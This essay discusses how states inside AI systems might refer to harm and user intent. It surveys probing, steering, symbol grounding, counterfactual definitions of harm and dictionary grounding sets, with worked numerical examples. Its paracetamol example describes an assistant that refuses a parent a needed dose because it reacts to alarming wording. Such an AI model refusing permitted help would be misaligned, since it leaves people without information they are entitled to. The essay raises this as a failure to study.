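# How concepts such as harm and user intent refer to things inside AI systems' world models

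## What does it mean for a state inside an AI system to refer to something?

Reference is the relation between a word, or a state inside a mind or machine, and the thing, kind or property it is about. The word "Paris" refers to a city in France, and so does a map of Paris or a wish to go there. Philosophers of language and mind have long asked what makes one thing refer to another. The question now matters in practice for AI safety because developers tell AI systems to avoid harm and to do what the user intends. These instructions can guide a system only if it has internal states that refer to harm and to the user's intent, and nobody writes those states into a modern AI system by hand.

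Suppose a parent asks a chat assistant for the largest dose of paracetamol she can give a three-year-old. The harm to avoid is damage to the child's liver, which is outside the computer. Inside, the computer multiplies arrays of numbers to turn the request into a reply. Some of these numbers may well differ between requests that end in injury and requests that don't. But the same numbers may differ just as reliably between texts with and without alarming words, or between answers that human raters marked as harmful during training and answers that they let pass. If the assistant "avoids harm" by keeping those numbers low, it matters which of these the numbers refer to, because an assistant that in fact avoids alarming words will refuse to tell the parent a dose she needs and will help with a dangerous request if the wording is bland.

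The user's intent raises the same difficulty. The parent wants her child's fever to come down safely, but the assistant has only her sentence to go on. A state that seems to represent what she wants may represent only what she typed.

A concept is a representation of one kind of thing or one property that a system can reuse in many different thoughts or computations. A world model is the set of internal states and rules that a system uses to represent how things are and predict how they will go. A world model's ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations that the system uses to describe the world. An ontology of keystrokes and page views may be good enough to predict a user's next click, even if it doesn't include people who want things.

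The ontology of some early programs can be read in their code. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, moved virtual blocks, cones and balls in response to English commands. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), the program specified what "red" and "block" corresponded to in its virtual world, and included an explicit axiom that no two blocks can be in the same place. Large language models are not given such definitions or axioms. Training adjusts a model's numerical weights until it predicts text well, and researchers then have to work out what ontology, if any, has formed inside it.

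### How researchers read and change internal states

As a neural network processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called an activation. Engineers often call any activation a "representation", which makes it sound as if every activation refers to something. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding points out this loose usage in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), and reserves the word for states that help explain what a system does. When a state represents a property in this sense, we can say that the system would have failed at its task if it had not represented that property.

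An activation of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. If activations for texts about harm tend to lie towards one side of that space and activations for other texts towards the opposite side, the direction from the other texts' activations to the harm texts' activations is a concept direction.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation had only three numbers, and that training on labelled sentences had given a harm probe the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a constant of −1. For "He pushed her down the stairs", the model computes the activation (1.4, 0.2, 0.6). The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to the constant, which gives a score of 2.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.9. The logistic function, which maps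 any score to a value between 0 and 1, turns this into a probability of 0.87 that the sentence describes harm. "He carried her bag down the stairs" has the activation (0.3, 0.9, 0.4), which gives a score of −1.1 and a probability of 0.25. The weights (2, −1, 0.5) are also a concept direction, since the probe's score rises as an activation moves along them.

Steering means changing activations along a direction during a run to see how behaviour changes. Adding half of (2, −1, 0.5) to the activation for the bag sentence gives (1.3, 0.4, 0.65) and raises the probe's output to 0.82. This increase follows from the arithmetic alone. The experiment tests how the altered activation affects the rest of the network, such as whether a model that continues the story now writes that the woman is hurt, or whether an assistant that was about to help now refuses.

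Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe, but they can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of many thousands. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongly active and label it with their summary of what those texts have in common, such as "physical injury". The method doesn't guarantee that the feature is about injury rather than the vocabulary of accident reports.

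A probe's success does not settle what a state inside a model refers to. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) compares probing with work in neuroscience, where classifiers decode from brain activity which stimulus a person received or which task she was doing, though an artificial network gives far more direct access to its internal states than any brain scanner. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives a strong form of the assumption behind much of the work on probing, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict that property from the model's activations. But a probe may score well because the activations are rich in information or, as *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) notes, because the probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. Even a probe too weak to do that establishes only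 a correlation, and the numbers in the paracetamol case correlated with three different things at once.

### Harnad's dictionary

The general problem is older than neural language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the interpretation of a formal symbol system could be intrinsic to the system and not just "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He was criticizing the AI programs of the day, which manipulated symbols by rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. A programmer who reads the symbol HARM in such a program thinks of injuries, but the program would run the same way if HARM were replaced throughout by G0417.

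Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. A learner who knows no language looks up a string of characters and finds only more strings to look up. She can become very good at learning which strings follow which without ever finding out that one of them refers to horses. An English dictionary has the same feature, though English speakers hardly notice it: "harm" leads to "injury", "injury" to "damage", and "damage" back to "harm". Harnad called this a merry-go-round. There is a separate literature on whether every such chain must be circular and how many words a learner would need to know beforehand to learn the rest from definitions.

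Harnad's complaint is narrower than John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, though people often confuse the two. Searle wanted to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Harnad asked only how a system's symbols could be about anything, whether or not the system understands them, and he thought the problem had a solution. He proposed connecting symbols to two kinds of non-symbolic representation: iconic ones, which preserve the shape of sensory input, and categorical ones, which pick out the features that all members of a category share. He expected neural networks to supply both well.

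Harnad's symbol grounding problem also arises for neural networks, which most AI systems now use. A language model's vectors are less arbitrary than a programmer's symbols, because training moves the vectors for words that occur in similar contexts close together. The position of the vector for "harm" therefore reflects how people use the word. But its nearness to the vector for "injury" is a relation between two vectors, and doesn't by itself connect either one to anything in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, and describe a language model as riding a carousel of numbers, as Harnad's programs rode a carousel of symbols.

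### Five things that "grounding" can mean

Researchers don't always mean the same thing when they say that a system's words have or lack "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of the term.

- Referential grounding ties a representation to the thing in the world that it is about. It ties "dog" to dogs, and it would tie a harm state to broken bones and damaged livers.
- Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to a system's own sensory and motor representations. Their example is "football", with its links to the movement of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a struck ball. "Harm" might have links to the sight of blood.
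- Relational grounding ties words to other words. Someone who learns that bachelors are unmarried males gets a hold on "bachelor" through "unmarried" and "male". The statistics of which words occur together also belong here, and these are what a language model gets from its training text.
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing. A user says "clean up this folder", and the assistant asks whether she wants files deleted or only sorted.
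- Epistemic grounding ties words to entries in a store of information. MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, matched a patient's symptoms against its stock of medical rules and facts. An assistant that looks up the paracetamol limit in a drug database does something similar.

All of these can be useful to an assistant, and the fourth bears directly on user intent. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. A database entry about livers is itself a representation, so we still need to explain how it comes to be about livers. Two speakers can align what they mean only if each already means something. A sensor's image of blood is also a representation. It may resemble blood, but then the resemblance is what connects it to blood, and that connection needs its own explanation.

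Relational grounding is the hardest kind to dismiss, because one could argue that a word's meaning is its place in a large enough web of other words. But indefinitely many webs are equally coherent, so coherence alone cannot determine which one fits the actual world. If someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout a book of driving directions, the relations between the words would barely change, but every driver would end up in the wrong place. Something outside the web has to determine which word refers to which side.

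So referential grounding is whatever makes an internal state be about something in the world, beyond its links to other states. This definition leaves open what the relation consists in, and Harnad disagrees with the two philosophers about that. In a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he agrees that the whole problem concerns the connection between words and their referents, but he takes that connection to be the capacity to recognise and manipulate the referents directly. "Apples" is directly grounded for a person who can pick out apples and handle them. Harnad says that not every word needs direct grounding, but enough words need it to support the rest, and a system that only processes text has no directly grounded words.

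Harnad writes that he only skimmed Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, and the two sides are partly talking past each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière define sensorimotor grounding as a link between a word and a sensory representation, which is easily shown to stay inside the system. Harnad means a connection that runs through the hand and eye to the apple itself, and their elimination argument does not address that version. The two sides disagree about whether a state can also refer to apples indirectly, through the words of people who have handled them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that it can, and that some language models have such states. This disagreement matters a great deal for the concept of harm, since an assistant that exists only as software has never been physically hurt.

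### A working test

We can test claims about particular states without settling that dispute. Philosophers who disagree about what reference ultimately is agree fairly well on the conditions a candidate state should meet. Nicholas Shea, whose theory Harding draws on, looks for internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and take part in internal processes, in the service of some task. Harding turns such ideas into three criteria for language models, which make a good working test. A state represents X if it carries information about X, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong about X.

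Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it does not represent fire to the chimney, because the chimney does not use the smoke to find out about the fire. There is also no sense in which smoke can be in error. Evolution selected certain neurons in the early visual cortex for detecting edges, so when one of them fires and there is no edge, that is an error. The usual way to account for error is to add a history of selection or learning, which gives the state a function it can fail to perform.

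Harding's contribution is to say how one would check each of these in a real network. For information she uses probes, and the link is exact. Write Z for the property and h for the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activation and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss, the standard measure of how far its predictions fall short, can never be lower in expectation than H(Z | h). So a good probe puts a floor under the information. If half the sentences in a test set describe harm, H(Z) is 1 bit. The toy probe above has a loss of 0.20 bits on the first sentence and 0.42 on the second, an average of about 0.31. A probe that kept this up over a large test set would show that the activations carry at least about 0.69 bits about whether a sentence describes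 harm.

Testing whether a model uses information about a property Z requires an intervention. The experimenter alters the activation so that probes for Z become less certain while probes for other properties read the same as before, then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a model that has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb, and puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If erasing the information about singular and plural leaves it at 50% each, the model was using that information. If it now puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", the intervention has changed the tense instead. By the same standard, erasing a state that represents harm should make an assistant worse at telling a dangerous dose from a safe one, without affecting its arithmetic or grammar.

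The condition of use partly addresses the worry about powerful probes. An activation can vary in more ways than the later layers respond to, a distinction Mallory draws in *Representation in LLMs* between the medium of a representation and its format. A probe may pick up on variation that has no effect on those layers. Harding therefore admits only probes that could plausibly stand in for how the rest of the network reads the activation, and suggests as rough constraints that they be linear and no larger than necessary.

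To test for error, the experimenter corrects the state in cases where the system fails. In a thought experiment of Harding's, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. This might be because some activation marks "waltzes" as a verb. To find out, the experimenter would push that activation towards "noun", leave the rest alone, and check whether the model now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. If it does, the activation had misrepresented the word.

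*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the error condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so don't belong among the criteria for identifying a representation. It also objects that Harding's verdicts hold only relative to a task, which makes them less general and less explanatory. The objection about tasks is a strong one when the concern is safety. The instruction to avoid harm applies to medical questions, computer code and gossip alike, and a harm state that the system consults only on medical questions gives no protection elsewhere. Running the test on many tasks would help, but it is laborious. The objection to the error condition seems weaker for this purpose. Without that condition, a state that responds to both injuries and crime novels is simply about "injuries or crime novels" and is never mistaken, but people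 who rely on an assistant need to be able to say that it mistook a crime novel for a threat.

Harding herself states a limitation that matters more here than either objection. The properties she discusses, such as parts of speech, can all count as properties of the text, and she deliberately sets the grounding problem aside. A state may pass all three parts of the test for "this text describes harm" but fail them for harm itself. Telling the two apart requires cases where only one is present, such as a murder scene in a novel, which describes harm but causes none, or a calm, friendly answer that misplaces the decimal point in a dose, which could cause harm without describing any. The experimenter also has to name X beforehand. In a 2026 blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that states in language models have contents that match no human concept,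 since these systems learned under pressures quite unlike ours. If a state had such contents, a test for harm would give a partial pass and would not show what the state was about.

Correcting a state requires knowing the right answer, which is harder for user intent than for harm. A grammar book has the answer for "waltzes", and a doctor can give it for a dose of paracetamol. Only the parent can know what they intended, and even they may not, because people often find out what they meant by an instruction only when they see the result.

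## How can harm and user intent be defined through other concepts?

To check whether a state inside an assistant represents harm correctly, an experimenter has to know which cases are harm. With a definition, she could identify them and would also learn which other concepts a system needs before it can have the concept of harm. But definitions can be circular, as in Harnad's example of a dictionary whose entries lead only to one another. Logicians avoid such circles by choosing in advance which terms to leave undefined.

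### Primitives, axioms and definability

A formal ontology is a written theory of the kinds, properties and relations in some domain, in a logical language that a computer can process. Its authors leave a few terms undefined, as primitives. They constrain these with axioms, which are sentences that the theory assumes to be true, and they introduce all other terms by definition. Bennett, in *Building Up* (2025), illustrates this with family relations. Given "female" and "is a parent of", we can define

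IsMotherOf(x, y) ↔ Female(x) ∧ IsParentOf(x, y),

which reads: x is the mother of y exactly when x is female and x is a parent of y. The term on the left must not occur on the right. If an axiom rules out that anyone is her own parent, it follows that nobody is her own mother, with no need for an axiom about mothers. Bennett considers this a significant advantage of building an ontology from definitions, since every new term inherits its constraints from the primitives.

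Padoa's method tests whether a term can be defined from certain others. We look for two situations that satisfy the axioms and match on all the other terms, but differ on the term in question. If such a pair exists, the term can't be defined from the others. For example, the facts about who is female and who is whose parent determine who is whose mother, but not who is whose mother-in-law, because the same people could have married differently. So "mother-in-law" can't be defined without "married" or something like it. The logician Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". If no such pair exists, the term can be defined from the others, though the definition may be very long.

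Bennett also builds a longer chain of definitions, from "part" to "molecule". Two things overlap if they share a part. An atom is a thing with no part other than itself. A molecule is a collection of atoms held together by bonds and not part of any larger such collection. This last step uses "bond", which no step defines, although Bennett calls parthood the only undefined primitive in the chain. Without "bond", the definition would not distinguish a molecule from a heap of atoms. Definitions of harm also contain an undefined term that is easy to overlook.

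### From harm to wellbeing

Philosophers have tried many times to define harm. One of them, Ben Bradley, concluded that the notion is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and should be replaced. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern quote him and disagree in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), partly because laws on AI already rely on the word. The European Commission's proposal for its AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

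A familiar definition of harm is a setback to someone's interests. We can define the terms in that definition, then the terms used to define those, and note at each step whether we reach an object, another abstraction, or something people do.

1. An event harms a person when it causes a setback to one of her interests. This leads to two abstractions, since nobody can point at a setback or an interest.
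2. An interest suffers a setback when it is in a worse state than it would otherwise have been in. This is an abstraction again, a comparison with a course of events that never happened. Bennett allows that definitions built up from physics may need extra primitives for possibility.
3. A person has an interest in something when her wellbeing depends partly on how that thing fares. Here the chain reaches an object. The child with the fever has an interest in her liver, which a doctor can examine.
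4. A person is, in the simplest case, a living human being, and so an object that others can see and weigh. Practice decides some of the other cases. Courts treat companies as legal persons, for example, and an assistant that avoids harming persons would need to know whether that covers a company's interest in its trade secrets.
5. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for her. Philosophers have explained it through pleasure, through satisfied desires and through lists of goods such as health and friendship, which are all abstractions. Hospitals often use a practice instead: a nurse asks the patient to rate her pain from 0 to 10 and writes down the answer.

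The chain also depends on the practice of consent, which it doesn't mention. A tattooist damages healthy skin, but hardly anyone calls this harm, because the customer consented. We could treat her consent as evidence that the tattoo serves her interests on balance, or we could add a clause to the first step that excludes setbacks to which the person has consented. Either way, we have to know what counts as consent. A signature usually counts, but not if the customer was drunk when she signed. A three-year-old can't consent to medical treatment, so her parent consents for her.

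### From intent to the request

A user's intent is the goal she is trying to achieve with her request. A goal is abstract, but its content can be about objects. The parent's goal is a sleeping child with a normal temperature. This is her goal because she wants it and will act to bring it about, which leads to the concept of a plan. Her plan is to find out the dose, measure the syrup and give it to the child. These events involve a spoon and a bottle, and they form a plan because she believes they will bring the fever down.

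A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, so the chain of definitions for intent leads to representation, which a theory of reference has to explain. People can still have the concept of intent without a theory of representation, as the parent does. But giving an assistant this chain of definitions isn't enough to explain how its states come to be about intent.

The request itself is not part of the definition. It is an object, a string of characters, and it is evidence of the goal. Suppose that 90% of parents who ask an assistant about paracetamol have a child with a fever, and 10% have a child who has already drunk from the bottle. Suppose also that 20% of the first group ask for "the largest dose", and 60% of the second group do. Then the probability that a parent who uses these words belongs to the second group is

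(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

The wording has raised the probability from 10% to 25%, so the assistant should neither ignore the possibility nor act as if it were settled. It can ask whether the child has already had any. Here the practice of asking for clarification links the request to the goal. The user's answer reveals her goal if she has a definite one. But if she hasn't made up her mind, the question may lead her to form an intention, and then there was no earlier fact about her intention for the assistant to get right.

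### Harm as a comparison between two outcomes

Researchers have worked out the second step of the harm chain, the comparison with what would otherwise have happened, in mathematical detail. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what they call the predominant philosophical account: an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. They compare the action with a specified default action. In simplified notation, the expected harm of an action a is

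h(a) = E[max(0, U(Y_default) − U(Y_a))].

Y_a is the outcome after action a, Y_default is the outcome the default action would have produced in the same circumstances, U is the person's wellbeing, and E is the average over possible circumstances, weighted by their probability. If the child's wellbeing would have been 70 by default and is 40 after the action, the harm is 30. If the action had raised it to 90, the harm would be 0, and the gain of 20 would count separately as benefit.

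The formula discards gains before it averages, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But everyone who would have survived untreated also survives with treatment 1, so its harm is 0. With treatment 2, half of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Both treatments increase average survival by 0.3 over no treatment, which equals benefit minus harm: 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2.

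No trial could measure that 0.1 directly, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The figure depends on the causal model's assumption that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would recover untreated. With the same survival rates, the harm of treatment 2 would be 0 if only patients who would have died untreated had the allergy, and 0.2 if only patients who would have recovered untreated had it.

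Richens and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, do without the causal model by training a system on outcomes that people have rated. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would serve the user at least as well on average and cause less harm. For any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, some change in how outcomes come about would make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the system trains again under the new conditions. The proof requires only that the user cares to some minimal degree about outcomes, but it doesn't show how likely such a change is. Accounting for harm can still make a large difference in practice. For the drug aripiprazole, with a default dose of zero, Richens and colleagues calculated that a dose somewhat below the most effective one would reduce expected harm by 90% and the effect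 on symptoms by only 2%.

All these calculations take place inside a model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI's own internal model, as the harm that the AI perceives. An assistant whose model of the liver is wrong could calculate a harm of 0 for a dangerous dose. The formula defines how harm depends on wellbeing and causation, but it doesn't explain how a system's states come to refer to either.

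### How much depends on the default

Suppose the assistant misplaces a decimal point, the parent gives that dose, and the child's wellbeing falls to 40. If the assistant had given no figure, the parent would have copied the same wrong one from a web forum, and the child's wellbeing would still have fallen to 40. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause brings about an outcome before another cause can. If the default is that the assistant stays silent, the formula gives 40 − 40 = 0, and the assistant did no harm. If the default is that it gives the correct dose, the child would have been at 70, and the harm is 70 − 40 = 30. Only the default differs between the two calculations. The word "otherwise" in the chain above refers to this default. Much of the meaning of "harm" therefore depends on what counts as the default, which the formula doesn't define.

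Beckers and colleagues give an example that shows the same thing without any pre-emption. Batman considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, he seems to have harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, he merely failed to benefit him. The causes are the same in both places, and we can assume the waiter would gain the same amount from a tip. Since only the harm differs, Padoa's method shows that harm is not definable from causation and wellbeing alone. The definition also needs a term that depends on a practice, in this case the local custom of tipping.

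A better choice of default doesn't solve every case. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The obvious default is that he has no heart attack, but then the cannonball kills him, so the heart attack counts as harmless. Both groups of researchers deal with this by holding part of what actually happened fixed while they change the rest.

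Richens and colleagues restrict the comparison to certain causal paths. In the paracetamol case, we would remove the assistant's wrong answer but still assume that the parent never read the forum. The child would then have been at 70, so the answer's direct harm is 30. They let whoever applies the definition choose the paths, and use two stories to explain why. In the first, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The two stories have the same causal model and the same numbers for Bob's outcomes, but intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues therefore count the direct effect for the theft, which gives a harm of 1, and the total effect for the shooting, which gives 0. They justify this by noting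 that Alice shot Bob precisely to spare him the torture. The choice of path can therefore depend on what the agent intended, so the chain for harm sometimes depends on the chain for intent.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing where Richens and colleagues use a default action. On their definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

- She ends up below the default level.
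- The event, rather than some alternative, actually caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for actual causation lets us hold other facts at their actual values. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him. By the same reasoning, the assistant's wrong dose harmed the child if the default level is 70.

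They add a third condition for "strict" harm, which is that simply switching to the alternative would not have made things worse. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision, injuring Bob, who is at the wheel. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If the model includes this option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the dispute is about which actions were available, but doesn't settle it.

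Each group has counterexamples to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug, to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the guidelines set the default action, the doctor took that action, so the harm is 0 under the definition of Richens and colleagues. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline for comparison, and that here we should compare with no treatment. In turn, they describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier, but a second sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had tried. No attempt could have succeeded, yet the officer harmed the soldier under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, because it lets us hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired.

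Each group also complains that the other's definition lets people adjust the inputs until they get the verdict they want, and both complaints seem right to me.

The definitions give the intuitive answer once someone who already knows it has chosen the default, the paths and the list of options. They are still useful in a courtroom, where people can argue about each choice separately, but a system that must judge new cases by itself needs a way to make these choices.

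### Which default, and for how long?

The default varies across formal work on AI. For software that helps human experts classify cases, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the prediction the expert would have made alone as the default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pairs of actions, and counts a person as harmed by the action that is better on average if the other action would have been better for her. In medicine, the usual default is the current standard of care.

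However, the standard of care changes, and Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm* that this can cause problems. They invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
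| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

A doctor wants to harm no more patients than she helps. Strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, so she may adopt them. Weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones would, so she may then switch to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would, so two switches that each met her standard have led to a treatment that fails it when compared with no treatment.

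Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities, which can never produce such a cycle. But averages can't distinguish the treatment that kills allergic patients from the one that kills nobody. A less drastic remedy is to keep the default fixed. The cycle in the tuberculosis example arises because the winner of each comparison becomes the default for the next. With a fixed default, every option gets a single number for its harm, and ranking options by a single number can't produce a cycle.

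### Young's argument that no specification is complete

If every definition of harm needs further inputs, perhaps no definition could ever be complete. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove this with information theory. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a system's specification. H(O) and I(O; I) are the same measures of uncertainty and information that Harding applies to activations. Young's theorem is that

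I(O; I) < H(O)

whenever harm is external to the specification. The specification always leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful.

Young also defines the safety-capability ratio, I(O; I) / H(O), as the share of the uncertainty that the specification removes. In Young's example, the classification of 1,000 medical triage cases has an entropy of 0.8 bits and a system captures 0.4 bits, so the ratio is 0.5. Young's second measure, semantic entropy, is how much people's interpretations of a word vary. If half of people take "harm" to mean physical injury, a quarter emotional distress and a quarter economic damage, its semantic entropy is 1.5 bits.

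The theorem does not follow from its premise. I(O; I) is always at most H(O), but it is strictly less only if someone who knew the specification would still be uncertain about the classification. Young's proof sketch bases this on the claim that O, being external, contains information that the specification lacks, which restates the conclusion. A coin is external to the paper on which a referee records each toss, yet the record still contains the full 1 bit per toss. Young's discussion of how to test the result uses the weaker "at most". A further conjecture, that any semantic entropy above zero rules out guaranteed alignment, has the same gap, because its supporting argument goes directly from H(O) > 0 to I(O; I) < H(O).

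The measures have problems too. A system that labelled every harmful case safe and every safe case harmful would have a perfect ratio of 1, since its labels determine the right ones. Young suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree, but disagreement is a different quantity. The entropy of the labels is 1 bit if raters agree on all 1,000 cases and call 500 of them harmful, and it is also 1 bit if they split evenly on every case. In the first situation, a good specification could capture all of the entropy. In the second, which is the only one that supports Young's thesis, no specification could predict a randomly chosen rater's verdict.

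The weaker claim that some specifications of harm are incomplete still holds. For example, a specification that covers causes and wellbeing but leaves out the default does not determine whether the waiter suffered harm, though adding the default settles the question. To prove that a complete specification is impossible, Young would have to show that some gap would remain however many inputs people added. Some of the paper's examples make this plausible. People come to recognise new kinds of harm, as when they add emotional harm to rules written for robots, and "minimise harm" doesn't determine whether a triage system should treat five moderately injured patients or one severely injured one. But this is evidence about how people use the word "harm", and information theory adds little to it. Young acknowledges that the proof rests on assumptions that others could challenge, and that sorting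 cases into harmful and harmless ignores degrees of harm.

Young's practical advice, to build systems that can operate safely while uncertain about what harm is, doesn't depend on the theorem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its designers specify a harmful event without committing to a mathematical definition of harm, which makes harm a primitive of the theory. The system's probabilities include uncertainty about how to interpret safety-relevant statements. A guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the probability of the harmful event by more than a set margin, compared with withholding it. The paper assumes that withholding, the default, is cautious and leads to inaction, and notes that settings where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. The parent's question is one such setting, because she may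 guess the dose if she gets no answer.

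## Where does a chain of definitions stop?

If we look up every word in a definition, then every word in those definitions, and so on, the chain must go on forever through new words, come back to a word we have already looked up, or reach a word that has no definition.

A dictionary has a limited number of words, so a chain of definitions can't go on forever without repeating one. In a dictionary of 25,000 words, any chain of 25,001 words repeats at least one. A person or a computer also has a limited stock of concepts, so a chain of definitions must either circle back or end in primitives, which are not defined by other concepts. Some philosophers think a large enough circle is harmless. Harnad thinks a learner can only break the circle by learning some words without definitions, and he and his colleagues in Montreal have tried to find out how many.

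### Breaking the circles in a small dictionary

Their method treats a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. It ignores small grammatical words such as "or", "no" and "someone". The eight-word dictionary below defines every word it uses except these.

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| harm | illness or injury |
| injury | damage to someone |
| damage | harm to something |
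| illness | no health |
| health | no illness |
| medicine | something against illness |
| safe | without harm |
| dangerous | not safe |

"Harm" has arrows coming in from "illness" and "injury", and arrows going out to "damage" and "safe".

We remove words that don't help define any other word. No definition uses "medicine" or "dangerous", so we remove both. After that, no remaining definition uses "safe", so we remove it too. Each of the five words left (harm, injury, damage, illness and health) still helps to define another, so we stop. These five words are the dictionary's kernel.

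The kernel contains two circles. "Harm" leads to "injury", "injury" to "damage" and "damage" back to "harm", while "illness" and "health" lead to each other. To break both circles, a learner has to know at least one word from each. A minimal grounding set, or MinSet, is a smallest possible set of words that breaks every circle, so here it has two words. Someone who already knows "health" and "damage" can look up "illness" and "injury", then "harm" and "medicine", then "safe", and finally "dangerous".

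Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008) proved in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* that, for any dictionary, a set of words is enough for learning all the rest if and only if it includes a word from every circle. If you know no word in some circle, you can never learn any of its words, because each one's definition contains another word from the circle that you would have to know first. If you know a word in every circle, the words you don't know form no circle among themselves. You can then start from any unknown word, trace back through the unknown words in its definition, and eventually reach one whose definition you fully understand. You learn that word and repeat the process until no unknown words are left.

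Our dictionary has six MinSets, since any of the three words in one circle can go with either of the two in the other. "Harm" is a primitive in the two MinSets that include it, and is defined through other words in the other four. Nothing in the dictionary favours one set over another. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a published exchange with a chatbot, Harnad makes the same point about "animal", which need not be in the MinSet because every MinSet has a path of definitions that leads to it. So if dictionaries are the only evidence, it is a mistake to ask whether harm is really a primitive concept.

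### The numbers for real dictionaries

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, applied the method to four English dictionaries, using only the first meaning of each word.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Core | MinSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 2,009 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 1,786 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 7,977 | 1,396 |
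| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 6,392 | 1,094 |

The core is the part of the kernel whose definitions use no words from outside it. In our small dictionary, the core is "illness" and "health". Someone who knows only those two words still can't use definitions to learn the words in the circle that contains "harm". Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call the kernel words outside the core satellites, and every MinSet they found included both core and satellite words.

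The MinSets come to about 1.5% of each dictionary. No known method quickly finds a MinSet in every possible dictionary. The researchers' software found exact solutions for Cambridge and Longman, but after several days of computing it had only near-optimal ones for the two larger dictionaries, so their true minimum may be a little lower. The compilers of Cambridge and Longman had tried to define everything using about 2,000 words that foreign learners were likely to know. The network showed that they hadn't kept to this list, and that fewer than a quarter as many words would break every circle of definitions.

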